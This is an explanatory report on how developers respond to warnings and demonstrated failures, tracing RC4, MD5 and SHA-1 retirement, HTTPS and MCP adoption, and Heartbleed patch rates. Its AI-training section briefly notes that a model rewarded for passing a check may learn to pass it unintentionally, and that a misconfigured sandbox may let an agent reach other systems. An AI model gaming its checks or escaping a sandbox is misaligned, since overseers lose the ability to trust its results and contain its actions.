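# How AI developers adopt or abandon safety and security practices after warnings and demonstrated failures

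## Warnings, demonstrated failures and retired practices

Specialists regularly publish weaknesses in the practices that software companies, including AI developers, rely on, such as the ciphers that protect logins and the tests that new versions must pass. Developers respond at very different speeds. According to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026), Windows updates completed the move away from RC4, an old cipher for network logins, in July 2026. Researchers had cracked RC4 years earlier, and attackers could exploit it to steal login credentials. Google was quicker with SHA-1, a formula for making digital fingerprints of data, which websites used in the certificates that prove their identity. In *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, Whalley (2016) announced that Google's browser would stop trusting those certificates at the end of January 2017. About a month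 after that planned cut-off, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, announced the first working attack in *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow* (2017).

### Practices, warnings and failures

A practice is a repeated way of building, testing or running software or an AI system, such as using a particular file format or following a rule about who monitors a test. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) distinguishes security tools, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, from the practices that companies base on them. It argues that these practices, rather than the capabilities of the tools, made developers' claims about safety acceptable. The distinction also helps in dating adoption. A developer adopts a practice when it starts to use it routinely, so a company that has run a good test only once has not adopted it.

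Some of these practices concern safety and others security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines safety as an AI system working without causing significant harm, whether through accident or misuse. It defines security as protecting the system, and the data and equipment around it, from theft, tampering and hijacking.

A warning is a reasoned claim that a practice can fail, made before anyone has shown it failing in realistic conditions. A mathematical proof that an attack would work, given enough computing power, is still a warning, because the owner of the practice can reply that nobody could afford the attack. A demonstrated failure is a public experiment, attack or accident in which the practice fails as warned. This definition excludes failures that a company keeps to itself because outsiders cannot date them, though they may well change what the company does.

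Retirement is the point at which a practice is off by default or refused. Advice to stop using it is not enough.

### From warning to retirement

A weak practice that developers eventually give up tends to pass through six stages:

1. Warning: someone publishes a reasoned case that the practice can fail.
2. Demonstration: someone makes it fail in public.
3. Available replacement: ordinary developers can obtain and install something safer.
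4. Discouragement: a vendor or standards body tells people to stop, while the old practice still works.
5. Removal by default: the old practice no longer works unless someone deliberately turns it on.
6. Remaining use: old equipment and special exceptions keep it alive.

A safer replacement can exist for years before it is practical to adopt. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the case of HTTPS, which encrypts what passes between a browser and a website. Engineers standardised it in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. A site needed a certificate, which cost money and was hard to install even for people who knew the field, while staying unencrypted did the site almost no direct harm.

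The end of RC4 illustrates the later stages. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* told customers that it was crucial to stop using the cipher. The first phase of the change let administrators turn on stricter behaviour early but altered no defaults. The April 2026 update changed the default, so accounts without an explicit setting received only tickets encrypted with AES, a newer cipher. By the definition above, this change retired RC4. Administrators could still return to a mode that only logged the problem, as Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* explains, until the July update removed that option. Even then, under the plan described in Heise's *Microsoft Sweeps RC4 Remnants from Kerberos*, administrators could keep RC4 by configuring it explicitly.

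Software makers call a feature "deprecated" when they discourage its use, though readers easily take the word to mean that the feature has been removed. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft revision of US government guidance, distinguishes "deprecated" from "disallowed". People may still use a deprecated algorithm, at some risk that the data's owner has to weigh, but they may no longer use a disallowed one for the stated purpose. A third status, "legacy use", permits an algorithm only for processing material that was protected earlier. An algorithm's status can vary by task. For example, the draft disallows the old cipher TDEA for encrypting keys but permits it, as legacy use, for decrypting them.

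A practice can remain in use long after it is discouraged. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and plans to end its last uses by 31 December 2030, so treating the deprecation date as the removal date would make the change look nineteen years faster than it is. A retirement date also needs to state who is retiring the practice and for which use. When Chrome dropped SHA-1 for public websites, Google kept an exception for companies' private networks (InfoQ, 2016).

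Dating the stages of each case gives two intervals. The first, from warning to demonstration, depends heavily on researchers and attackers, and on how much skill and computing the attack takes. Developers have little control over its length, but they could use it to act before anyone suffers a public failure. The second, from demonstration to retirement, is better evidence of how developers respond, because they can no longer say the failure is only theoretical.

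If a developer retires a practice before any demonstrated failure, the interval from demonstration to retirement is negative. For Chrome and SHA-1, it is about minus one month. Google acted before the attack but, according to Whalley, more than eleven years after the first signs of weakness. If no demonstration ever occurs, only the time from warning to retirement can be measured.

Other cases have no end date yet. DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic proof to the directory that turns website names into network addresses, dates from 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues report that its adoption is still in single digits. For unfinished cases, the time elapsed so far is the minimum that adoption will take. Leaving them out of an average would make the industry look faster than it is.

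### How developers build and test AI models

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

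A trained model is a very large collection of numbers saved in files. Some developers publish these files as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Anyone who runs such a model has to open files that a stranger made, so the choice of file format affects security as well as convenience.

The model is only one part of the product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Some protections, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, are in those other components. Developers can change a filter without retraining the model.

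After the first stage of training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score may reflect people's preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it in a way that nobody intended.

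Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that responded immediately suggested a sugar cube, while a reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and got it right. The chain of thought can indicate how a model arrived at its answer, which helps anyone checking the model's behaviour. Developers have to decide whether to score it during training, along with the answer, or only read it.

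An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. It may create files, act on websites or hand work to other agents, with little human oversight. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies agents as a rapidly growing source of risk and makes it a priority to develop and codify good practice for managing them.

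The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, has already gone through several of the stages above. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and in March 2025 its specification gained an optional method of controlling access to restricted servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a study of servers with access controls found that 96.6% of those tested had flaws in how they handled one part of this method, the registration of new clients. Eight months after the method was introduced, the November 2025 specification moved towards a replacement but kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

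MCP also shows that people can disagree about whether a failure counts. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits passed a command from a configuration file straight to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who could influence that file could run their own code. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that users can trust their configuration, and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. The technical facts are hardly in dispute, but the two sides disagree about whether an attacker could realistically gain access to the file and, if so, who is responsible. One proposed fix would also have broken startup for every existing server launched by such a command.

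Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop programs inside it from reaching other systems. They may cut off internet access or limit which files the agent can open. How well a sandbox works depends on its settings, and one network connection left open by mistake may be enough to let an agent reach other systems.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the tasks or their answers are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score will be too high. Scores have limits even without contamination. Bengio and colleagues write that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world, a problem they call an "evaluation gap".

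Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most take an if-then form. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would add certain protections. The company writes the framework itself and can change it unless a law or contract prevents that. Retiring a commitment in a framework may therefore remove a protection, unlike the retirement of RC4, which was unsafe.

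### Selection and cause

Famous failures are a poor sample for studying how developers respond to warnings, because a break-in makes the news, while a setting that an engineer changes after reading a paper is usually recorded only in a change log. In a hypothetical case, developers drop 70 of 100 weak practices after a warning and the other 30 only after a public failure. If 90% of the failures but only 10% of the quiet changes became well known, a historian would find 27 failures and 7 quiet changes, and would conclude that almost 80% of reforms needed a disaster, when the true share was 30%. Any large difference in publicity between failures and quiet changes would bias the result in the same direction.

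Warnings about attacks that never happened are even harder to find, since few people write about them. They matter for judging developers who waited to act, because if most warnings of a certain type are never followed by an attack, waiting was more reasonable than the famous cases suggest.

There is no complete list of AI cases from which to draw a fairer sample. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Outsiders also know little about how companies develop and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those they use only internally. The dates given for many practices therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose.

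Timing can also mislead about cause. The browser cut-offs for SHA-1 were planned before the SHA-1 attack, though both fell in early 2017. InfoQ had reported the timetables of Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in November 2016, and those followed plans from the year before. Attack research still played some part. Whalley justified Google's cut-off by pointing to recent work that made a real attack look imminent, which was a much stronger warning than the one available in 2005.

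Bucknall and colleagues attribute the spread of HTTPS to a service called Let's Encrypt, which made certificates free and simpler to get, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a US government rule that all federal websites support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These came too close together to tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

Comparing organisations that faced different pressures in the same years is more informative. The payment card industry required HTTPS for financial transactions, and payment sites adopted it early, while most of the web stayed unencrypted for about two decades. This is fairly good evidence that a requirement can work, though payment sites also had more to lose from eavesdropping and might have encrypted sooner anyway.

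## How MD5 and SHA-1 were retired

MD5 and SHA-1 did the same job in website certificates, and cryptographers found the same type of flaw in both. Many certificate issuers kept using MD5 until researchers exploited the flaw to forge a certificate, but browser makers set a date for dropping SHA-1 more than two years before anyone had demonstrated a failure. Because the two cases are otherwise so similar, comparing them is a good test of whether developers need a public failure before they give up a practice.

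### How a collision becomes a forged certificate

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. An MD5 hash has 128 bits and a SHA-1 hash has 160. There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision, and a hash function is safe for signatures only as long as nobody can find a collision.

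Collisions matter because a digital signature on one file is equally valid for any other file with the same hash. Bellovin and Rescorla explain in *Deploying a New Hash Algorithm* that signature methods such as RSA are far too slow to run over a whole message, so the signer hashes the message and signs the hash. Hoffman and Schneier (2013), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, give the example of two contracts with the same hash, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The victim signs the $10 contract, and the attacker moves the signature to the $10,000 one.

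A website certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular site. Companies known as certificate authorities sign these statements, and browsers accept any certificate with a valid signature from an authority they trust. An attacker who can produce suitable collisions can exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker prepares two certificates with the same hash. One is an ordinary certificate for a website the attacker owns, and the other makes its holder a certificate authority.
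2. The attacker asks a real authority to sign the ordinary one. The authority fills in the serial number and dates itself, so the attacker has to predict them.
3. The authority checks the request, finds nothing wrong and signs the hash.
4. The attacker copies the signature onto the other certificate. Browsers accept it, and the attacker can now issue certificates for any site.

In a collision attack, the attacker has to make both files in advance, so the attack does not work against an honest site's existing certificate. Matching an existing file requires a preimage attack, which is far harder, and nobody has a practical one for MD5 or SHA-1. A certificate authority can also block the collision attack by choosing serial numbers at random, without changing its hash function.

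### What a collision costs

Even an ideal hash function has collisions that someone with enough computing power could find. A set of q different messages contains about q²/2 pairs, and for an n-bit hash each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of matches is therefore about q²/2^(n+1), which reaches one half when q is 2^(n/2). Cryptographers call this value of q the birthday bound, after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

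The bound is 2^64 operations for MD5 and 2^80, or about 1.2 million billion billion, for SHA-1. A cryptographer "breaks" a hash function by finding collisions with less work than that. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a method for SHA-1 that needed 2^69 operations, 2,048 times fewer than the bound.

Hoffman and Schneier give a way of turning such counts into money. They assumed that one SHA-1 operation takes about 1,000 processor cycles, that a server in 2013 delivered 2^61 cycles a year, and that renting one cost about $350 a year. Their method gives these figures:

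| Attack on SHA-1 | Operations | Times cheaper than by design | Cost at 2013 server prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying messages at random | 2^80 | 1 | about $190 billion |
| Wang's method, 2005 | 2^69 | 2,048 | about $92 million |
| First public collision, 2017 | 2^63 | 131,072 | about $1.4 million |

The 2017 collision cost much less than $1.4 million. TLSeminar, a course website on web encryption, reports that the researchers estimated the cost at $110,000 for rented cloud computing. They used about 6,500 years of ordinary processor time and 100 years of graphics processor time, which is cheaper for this type of work. Stevens, Karpman and colleagues wrote on the attack's website that it would take 110 graphics processors a year, while trying messages at random would take 12 million graphics processors a year. By then, an MD5 collision took 30 seconds on a smartphone.

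According to Bellovin and Rescorla, the cryptographer Adi Shamir told a conference in 2005 that Wang had already improved her method to 2^63 operations. Specialists therefore had a roughly correct estimate of the computation required twelve years before anyone carried out the attack in 2017. During those years, computing became cheaper and researchers solved the hard problem of running the attack at full scale.

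The forecasts in dollars were fairly good too. In 2013 Hoffman and Schneier expected a collision to cost about $43,000 in 2017, and the real attack cost about two and a half times as much. Their forecast for 2021 was $700 but should have been about $11,000, because they assumed that computing power would double every two years but multiplied it by much more after 2017. This mistake did not affect the important conclusion for anyone planning a replacement, which was that organised criminals could afford a collision by the middle of the decade.

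### MD5: collisions, a forged authority and Flame

In 1996, the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found the first serious weakness in MD5. It was a collision in the compression function, which MD5 applies repeatedly to work through a long file. Dobbertin chose the starting value himself, whereas MD5 fixes it, so this was not a collision in MD5 as people used it. His result was a warning in the sense of the previous section.

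In the summer of 2004, Wang's team published real MD5 collisions. By early 2005, another researcher could find one in eight hours on an ordinary computer. Around the same time, Lenstra, Wang and de Weger made two certificates with different keys and identical signatures. Because both carried the same name, the holder could not use them to pose as anyone else. Hoffman and Schneier called the possible misuse of such a pair far-fetched, but Bellovin and Rescorla thought the result came uncomfortably close to a real attack.

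Many certificate authorities kept signing with MD5. According to Hoffman and Schneier, this is why a group of researchers built a rogue certificate authority in 2008 that all the common browsers accepted. They used a more powerful attack, a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two colliding files can begin with different text. The name comes before the key in a certificate, so this attack allows the two certificates to carry different names.

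Most certificate authorities then stopped using MD5, and by April 2013 most browsers had stopped accepting it. The authorities had ignored a collision and a pair of colliding certificates, and they acted only when someone forged a certificate that could do harm. The 2008 attack needed an authority with predictable serial numbers, so those that already chose theirs at random had some reason to feel safe. Böck (2021), in *RFC 9155 deprecates MD5 and SHA-1 signatures in TLS handshake messages*, notes that authorities no longer use predictable serial numbers.

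Some systems still used MD5 after the forgery. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, malware whose makers had used an MD5 collision to obtain false Microsoft code-signing certificates, which make malicious software look as if it came from Microsoft. By then, the underlying weakness had been public for almost eight years, and a working forgery for more than three.

MD5 also remained in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser and a server sign some of the messages they exchange when they set up a connection, and TLS 1.2 still allowed MD5 and SHA-1 for these signatures. In 2015 researchers developed SLOTH, an attack on these signatures. Six years later the IETF, the internet's main standards body, removed both functions from them in a standard called *RFC 9155* (Velvindron, Moriarty and Ghedini, 2021). The standard forbids browsers to offer either function and requires servers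 to end a connection if a browser signs with one. These rules amount to a retirement, at least for software that follows them.

### SHA-1: a deadline before the collision

Soon after Wang's result, Burr (2006) wrote for NIST in *Cryptographic Hash Standards* that using MD5 or SHA-1 was no longer advisable in some applications, and expected more attacks over the next several years. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Commercial websites did not have to follow NIST, and many kept their SHA-1 certificates.

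The browser makers had more power over the certificate authorities. In September 2014 Google announced a plan to phase out SHA-1. That month Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, agreed with Microsoft and Google that authorities should issue no new SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should not trust any after 1 January 2017. A collision attack needs a fresh signature from an authority, so ending new signatures first prevented new forgeries and gave sites another year to replace their existing certificates.

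In October 2015, less than three months before the deadline for new SHA-1 certificates, the industry was voting on a proposal to postpone it by a year. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin then published *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (2015), which reported the same type of partial result that Dobbertin had obtained for MD5. Their computation took ten days on 64 graphics processors. They urged the industry to reject the extension and said they hoped it had learned from MD5. The browser makers considered ending trust in SHA-1 six months early, according to CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff*.

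They did not bring the date forward, but the deadline for new certificates largely held. According to Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016), certificate authorities mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for the web in January 2016. SHA-1's share of web use, as measured in Firefox, fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October.

Firefox began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates around the start of 2016, but Mozilla soon had to allow them again. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* explains that some users were behind network appliances that intercepted all their connections. If the appliance signed with SHA-1, the block interfered with every site those users tried to visit. SecurityWeek reports that in February 2016 Mozilla also allowed the certificate company Symantec to issue nine new SHA-1 certificates to Worldpay, a payment processor. For the final cut-off,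 Mozilla measured how many people a change would affect, then switched SHA-1 off for a growing share of Firefox users.

The last steps fell within six weeks in early 2017:

- 15 January 2017: the researchers found their collision, according to Karpman (2018), in *Finding collisions for SHA-1*.
- 25 January: Google released Chrome 56, as recorded in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2017). The update reached users over the following days and weeks.
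- 23 February: the researchers published the collision, in Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017) and elsewhere.
- 24 February: Mozilla extended its block to all Firefox users, on the schedule given in Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017). Some installations could not receive the new setting remotely and changed only with the next version.

Google's cut-off came ten days after the researchers privately produced a collision and 29 days before they announced it. Google employees were among the researchers, so the company may already have known that a collision was close when it confirmed the cut-off in November 2016. That can hardly explain the timetable, since the January 2017 target dated from 2014. Mozilla finished disabling SHA-1 in Firefox a day after the announcement, but it had been doing so in stages since January. Microsoft planned to start blocking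 SHA-1 certificates in February 2017, though this plan is weaker evidence than a release would be.

By then, Mozilla put the affected share of web traffic at well under 0.1%. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless described SHA-1 as still widely used for document and certificate signatures. Both can be true because busy sites account for most traffic, so even a tiny share of traffic could include many small sites that had not moved away from SHA-1.

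The 2017 collision would not have been enough to repeat the 2008 forgery, because both files had to begin with the same text. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reported the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, in which the files can begin with different text. They applied it to PGP, an email encryption system in which users sign one another's keys to vouch for them. The major browsers had stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates years before, so there was no need to test whether the method would fool them. NIST plans to end the last approved uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's announcement.

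### Whether a demonstration was needed

The table takes the first public collision as the demonstrated failure. A negative interval means that the retirement came first.

| Function and use | Warning | First public collision | Retirement | Warning to collision | Collision to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, website certificates | 1996 | 2004 | between 2008 and April 2013 | 8 years | 4 to 9 years |
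| MD5, TLS 1.2 signatures | 1996 | 2004 | December 2021 | 8 years | 17 years |
| SHA-1, signatures under NIST rules | 2005 | February 2017 | end of 2013 | 12 years | −3 years |
| SHA-1, certificates in Chrome | 2005 | February 2017 | 25 January 2017 | 12 years | −29 days |
| SHA-1, certificates in Firefox | 2005 | February 2017 | 24 February 2017 | 12 years | 1 day |
| SHA-1, TLS 1.2 signatures | 2005 | February 2017 | December 2021 | 12 years | almost 5 years |
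| SHA-1, last uses under NIST rules | 2005 | February 2017 | 31 December 2030 (planned) | 12 years | almost 14 years |

The contrast between MD5 and SHA-1 is larger if the first chosen-prefix attack, rather than the first collision, counts as the demonstrated failure. A collision alone shows that a hash function is broken, but a certificate authority could still say that nobody had forged a certificate. By the chosen-prefix measure, MD5 in certificates failed in 2008 and was retired within five years, while SHA-1 failed in 2020, three years after Chrome and Firefox had dropped it.

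NIST and the browser makers all set their deadlines for SHA-1 while the best public attack was still theoretical, so its retirement did not require a demonstrated collision. A demonstration was not always enough to end a practice, either. MD5 remained in TLS signatures for 17 years after the first collision, and the makers of Flame could still exploit it more than three years after the rogue certificate authority was demonstrated.

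By 2014, everyone involved had seen a theoretical weakness in MD5, a closely related function, lead to a forged certificate and then to malware, and they could expect the same to happen with SHA-1. The certificate company DigiCert made this comparison in *Mozilla to Add SHA-1 Security Warnings* (2014), noting that attackers had already used MD5 collisions to obtain fraudulent certificates. MD5's failure therefore probably provided some of the motivation to abandon SHA-1 that a demonstrated attack on SHA-1 would otherwise have provided. It is hard to say how much, since NIST and the browser makers also had steadily falling estimates of what such an attack would cost.

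Some organisations waited for proof before replacing SHA-1. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, who used a good deal of computing time to find a real collision, thought many companies had been reluctant to switch mainly because finding one seemed impractical.

### Why replacement was hard

Part of the delay came from the protocols that used these hash functions and had little to do with doubt about the attacks. Bellovin and Rescorla examined the main security protocols soon after the 2005 results and found that none was ready for a new hash function, although better ones already existed.

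TLS let a browser and a server agree on a set of algorithms at the start of each connection, including a hash function, but that choice covered only the check on whether someone had altered the data in transit. The specification fixed the hash functions for other purposes. For an RSA signature, for example, both sides had to compute an MD5 hash and a SHA-1 hash and join them together. The designers wanted the signature to remain secure if one function broke. This protection was weaker than it looked, because both functions descend from an older one, MD4, and might share its faults. The fixed combination also prevented anyone from dropping MD5 from these signatures without changing the protocol at both ends.

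Certificates were also a problem because a browser could not tell the server which hash functions it supported. A server could hold one certificate signed with SHA-1 and another signed with a newer function, but if it sent one the browser could not verify, the connection would fail. Bellovin and Rescorla proposed a new message in which the browser would list the functions it supported. DSA, a rival to RSA, was harder to fix because its standard allowed only SHA-1, so replacing the hash function meant replacing the signature method too.

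Signed email was harder still, because sender and recipient do not negotiate a hash function before the first message. A sender could sign twice, once with an old function and once with a new one. But when Bellovin and Rescorla asked developers how their programs would handle this, some said their programs checked only the first signature, and others said theirs showed an error. Using the old, weak function was therefore most likely to produce a readable message.

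While a hash function is being replaced, some programs support only the old function, some support both, and eventually some support only the new one. Programs that support both have to keep accepting the old function, or their users can't communicate with anyone who hasn't upgraded. An attacker can exploit this by posing as an old program, in what is called a downgrade attack. If the attacker also has a forged certificate, the only complete defence is to disable the old function.

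A bank that bought a certificate signed with a newer function got almost no protection from forgery, because an attacker could still present browsers with a forged SHA-1 certificate in the bank's name. The bank's customers were protected only once their browsers rejected all SHA-1 certificates. So each website had to pay for the change before it could benefit, and the benefit depended on what a few browser makers decided. This is probably why agreed deadlines worked after years of advice had failed.

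Bellovin and Rescorla also observed that options nobody uses tend not to work. Most protocol specifications offered a choice of algorithms, but developers had hardly ever tested a change, and assumptions about MD5 and SHA-1 were spread throughout the protocols and their implementations. Bellovin and Rescorla recommended building in the choice and announcing it early in each connection. TLS 1.2, released in 2008, let the two sides choose a hash function for signatures, but MD5 and SHA-1 remained among the options for another 13 years.

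### Uses that remain in 2025 and 2026

Collisions do not endanger every use of a hash function. RFC 9155, still a current standard in May 2026, does not deprecate SHA-1 in TLS 1.2 when it is used in HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the hash to detect altered data. An attacker who does not know the key cannot prepare a collision. According to Böck, developers are phasing out the parts of TLS that use SHA-1 this way for other reasons. NIST's plan also permits some uses of SHA-1 until the end of 2030.

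Velvindron and colleagues warned that some TLS 1.2 software might still fall back to SHA-1. Forbidding the fallback in a standard does not update old servers that nobody maintains. Bellovin and Rescorla had predicted this problem when they wrote that old systems never quite die off.

Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, still created new projects with SHA-1 by default in 2025. Git names every saved version by its hash. Converting an existing project to another hash function changes every name, so the names no longer match those in other people's copies.

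Digital forensics investigators have also held on to MD5. They use hashes to recognise known files and to show that evidence has not changed. In 2018 a forensics working group accepted MD5 and SHA-1 for these purposes, though not for signatures. Schneier (2018), in *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018*, agreed that this was technically correct, since the known attacks do not let anyone make a new file with the same hash as an existing one, but thought it bad form to accept the functions for any purpose. A commenter who said he had written a tool for looking up known files replied that he had dropped the stronger hash functions from it because more than 99.9% of queries used MD5. Another commenter warned that someone could write a harmless game and a piece of malware with the same MD5 hash, wait for the game to enter the list of safe files, and then use the malware.

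## How fast known flaws are fixed, and what speeds it up

MD5 and SHA-1 took years to replace, partly because browsers, servers and certificate authorities all had to change. Most security flaws are easier to repair. The program's maintainer releases a corrected version, called a patch, and each operator installs it. The share of vulnerable machines usually falls quickly at first, then more slowly, and nearly levels off before reaching zero.

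### Heartbleed and the repair curve

The Heartbleed flaw, which the OpenSSL project disclosed on 7 April 2014, is an unusually well-documented example of this pattern. OpenSSL is free software that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the other end is still connected by sending a short message for it to repeat. The sender also states the message's length, which the faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back those few characters followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory. Sometimes that included the server's private key, the secret it uses to prove its identity.

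In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues measured how quickly operators responded. They sent servers a heartbeat with no content and a stated length of zero. Vulnerable servers answer this message with random padding, while correct ones ignore it, so the researchers could detect the flaw without reading anyone's memory. Starting two days after the disclosure, they repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of all internet addresses. A bug in their scanner recorded some failed tests as safe results, and they estimated the rate of these errors at 6.5% to 10.5%.

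"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that 24% to 55% of popular sites offering HTTPS were vulnerable when the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014. After 22 hours, only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable. Among the top million, the share of HTTPS sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with almost all of the drop in the first two weeks.

A simple formula describes the curve:

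V(t) = F + (V0 − F) · 2^(−t/h)

V(t) is the percentage of sites still vulnerable after t days, V0 is the percentage at the start, and F is the percentage that nobody ever fixes. The half-life, h, is the time operators take to fix half of the sites that they will ever fix. For Heartbleed, V0 is 11.5% on 9 April, and we can use the 4 June figure, 3.1%, for F. The same team's interim results, in Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014), put the share at 5.2% on 16 April. Over those seven days the fixable part fell from 8.4 points to 2.1, a quarter of its starting value. Seven days were two half-lives, so h was 3.5 days. For 26 April the formula gives 3.4%, which agrees with the very small decline that the team saw after that date.

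The formula doesn't fit the first two days. Extended back to 7 April, it gives a vulnerable share of about 16%, well below the lowest estimate for that date. To fall from 24% or 55% to 11.5% in two days, the share must have halved every 0.8 to 1.5 days. Well-staffed sites probably fixed the flaw first and left a slower group behind, so a single half-life averages over operators who differ widely.

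The area under the curve measures total exposure, in percentage points multiplied by days. Over a period T much longer than h, it is about F·T + (V0 − F)·h/ln 2. For the 56 days from 9 April to 4 June, this is 174 + 42 = 216, so the sites that nobody fixed account for four-fifths of the exposure. Fixing the other sites twice as fast would have reduced the total by 10%, while halving the number left unfixed would have reduced it by 37%. This calculation understates the importance of speed, because attackers start early. Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed less than 22 hours after the disclosure, and found no sign of earlier attempts in the network records they had.

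Separate scans of the whole internet show the same slowing. Kudelski Security (2014) found 1.76 million vulnerable machines on 10 April and 1.47 million on 13 April. The number fell by 9% on the first day, 6% on the second and 2% on the third, although the last two days were a weekend. But ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies and cloud providers, held more than half of the vulnerable machines, and when three hosting companies patched theirs on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share across the whole internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

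### Exposed keys and notified operators

Installing the patch stopped the leak but did nothing about a key that an attacker had already copied. To be safe, an operator also had to generate a new key, get a new certificate for it and have the old certificate revoked. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April replaced their certificates within a month, though 73% of vulnerable machines received the patch in that time. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same private key and so gained no protection, which means that fewer than 9% of these popular sites completed the repair. These were the slower sites, since the group excluded operators who had patched within two days. A second study, by Zhang and colleagues, also found surprisingly little certificate replacement, according to Communications of the ACM.

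Operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had patched an older flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, but they replaced their certificates more slowly. Researchers discovered in 2008 that Debian had been producing keys so predictable that an attacker could list them all. Every key affected by that flaw was certainly unsafe, whereas a key on a server with Heartbleed was unsafe only if someone had stolen it. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that operators did not replace their certificates after Heartbleed because the danger was less definite.

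Three weeks after the disclosure, when patching had nearly stopped, the team tested whether a direct message would restart it. They took the vulnerable machines found in a scan on 24 April and excluded embedded devices such as printers and firewalls, which made up 56% of the total and which administrators probably could not patch. They looked up each network's published complaints address and randomly divided the contacts into two groups. On 28 April they emailed each contact in the first group a list of its network's vulnerable machines, and on 7 May they did the same for the second group.

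| | Notified 28 April | Not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun patching after 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun patching after 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The email raised the share of contacts that had begun fixing their machines after eight days by 47%, or almost 13 percentage points. The other group caught up once it got its email, and both levelled off at around 57%. Because the team assigned the groups at random, this is much stronger evidence that the email caused the increase than a comparison of dates would be. The measure is lenient, though, because a contact counted as having begun once a single machine on its list was fixed.

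All seventeen contacts who answered a short survey had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email came, so ignorance of the flaw does not seem to have been the problem. They most often said that they did not control the machines that were still vulnerable or that their own scans had missed them. For these operators, the useful part of the email was probably the list of addresses. The sample is small, and people who answer surveys may be better informed than those who do not.

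### Publication and deadlines

Operators can't install a patch until the software's maker, or vendor, has written one. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus to test whether publicity made vendors faster. They estimated that publishing a flaw made a vendor with no patch yet almost two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that chance didn't otherwise change over time, publication would cut a median wait of 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies selling closed software.

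These findings are observational, so published flaws may have differed from unpublished ones in ways the records do not capture. Publication also informs attackers. Under a fixed deadline, the researcher reports the flaw privately and announces in advance when the details will become public. This is meant to keep most of the pressure to fix the flaw while reducing the risk of attack.
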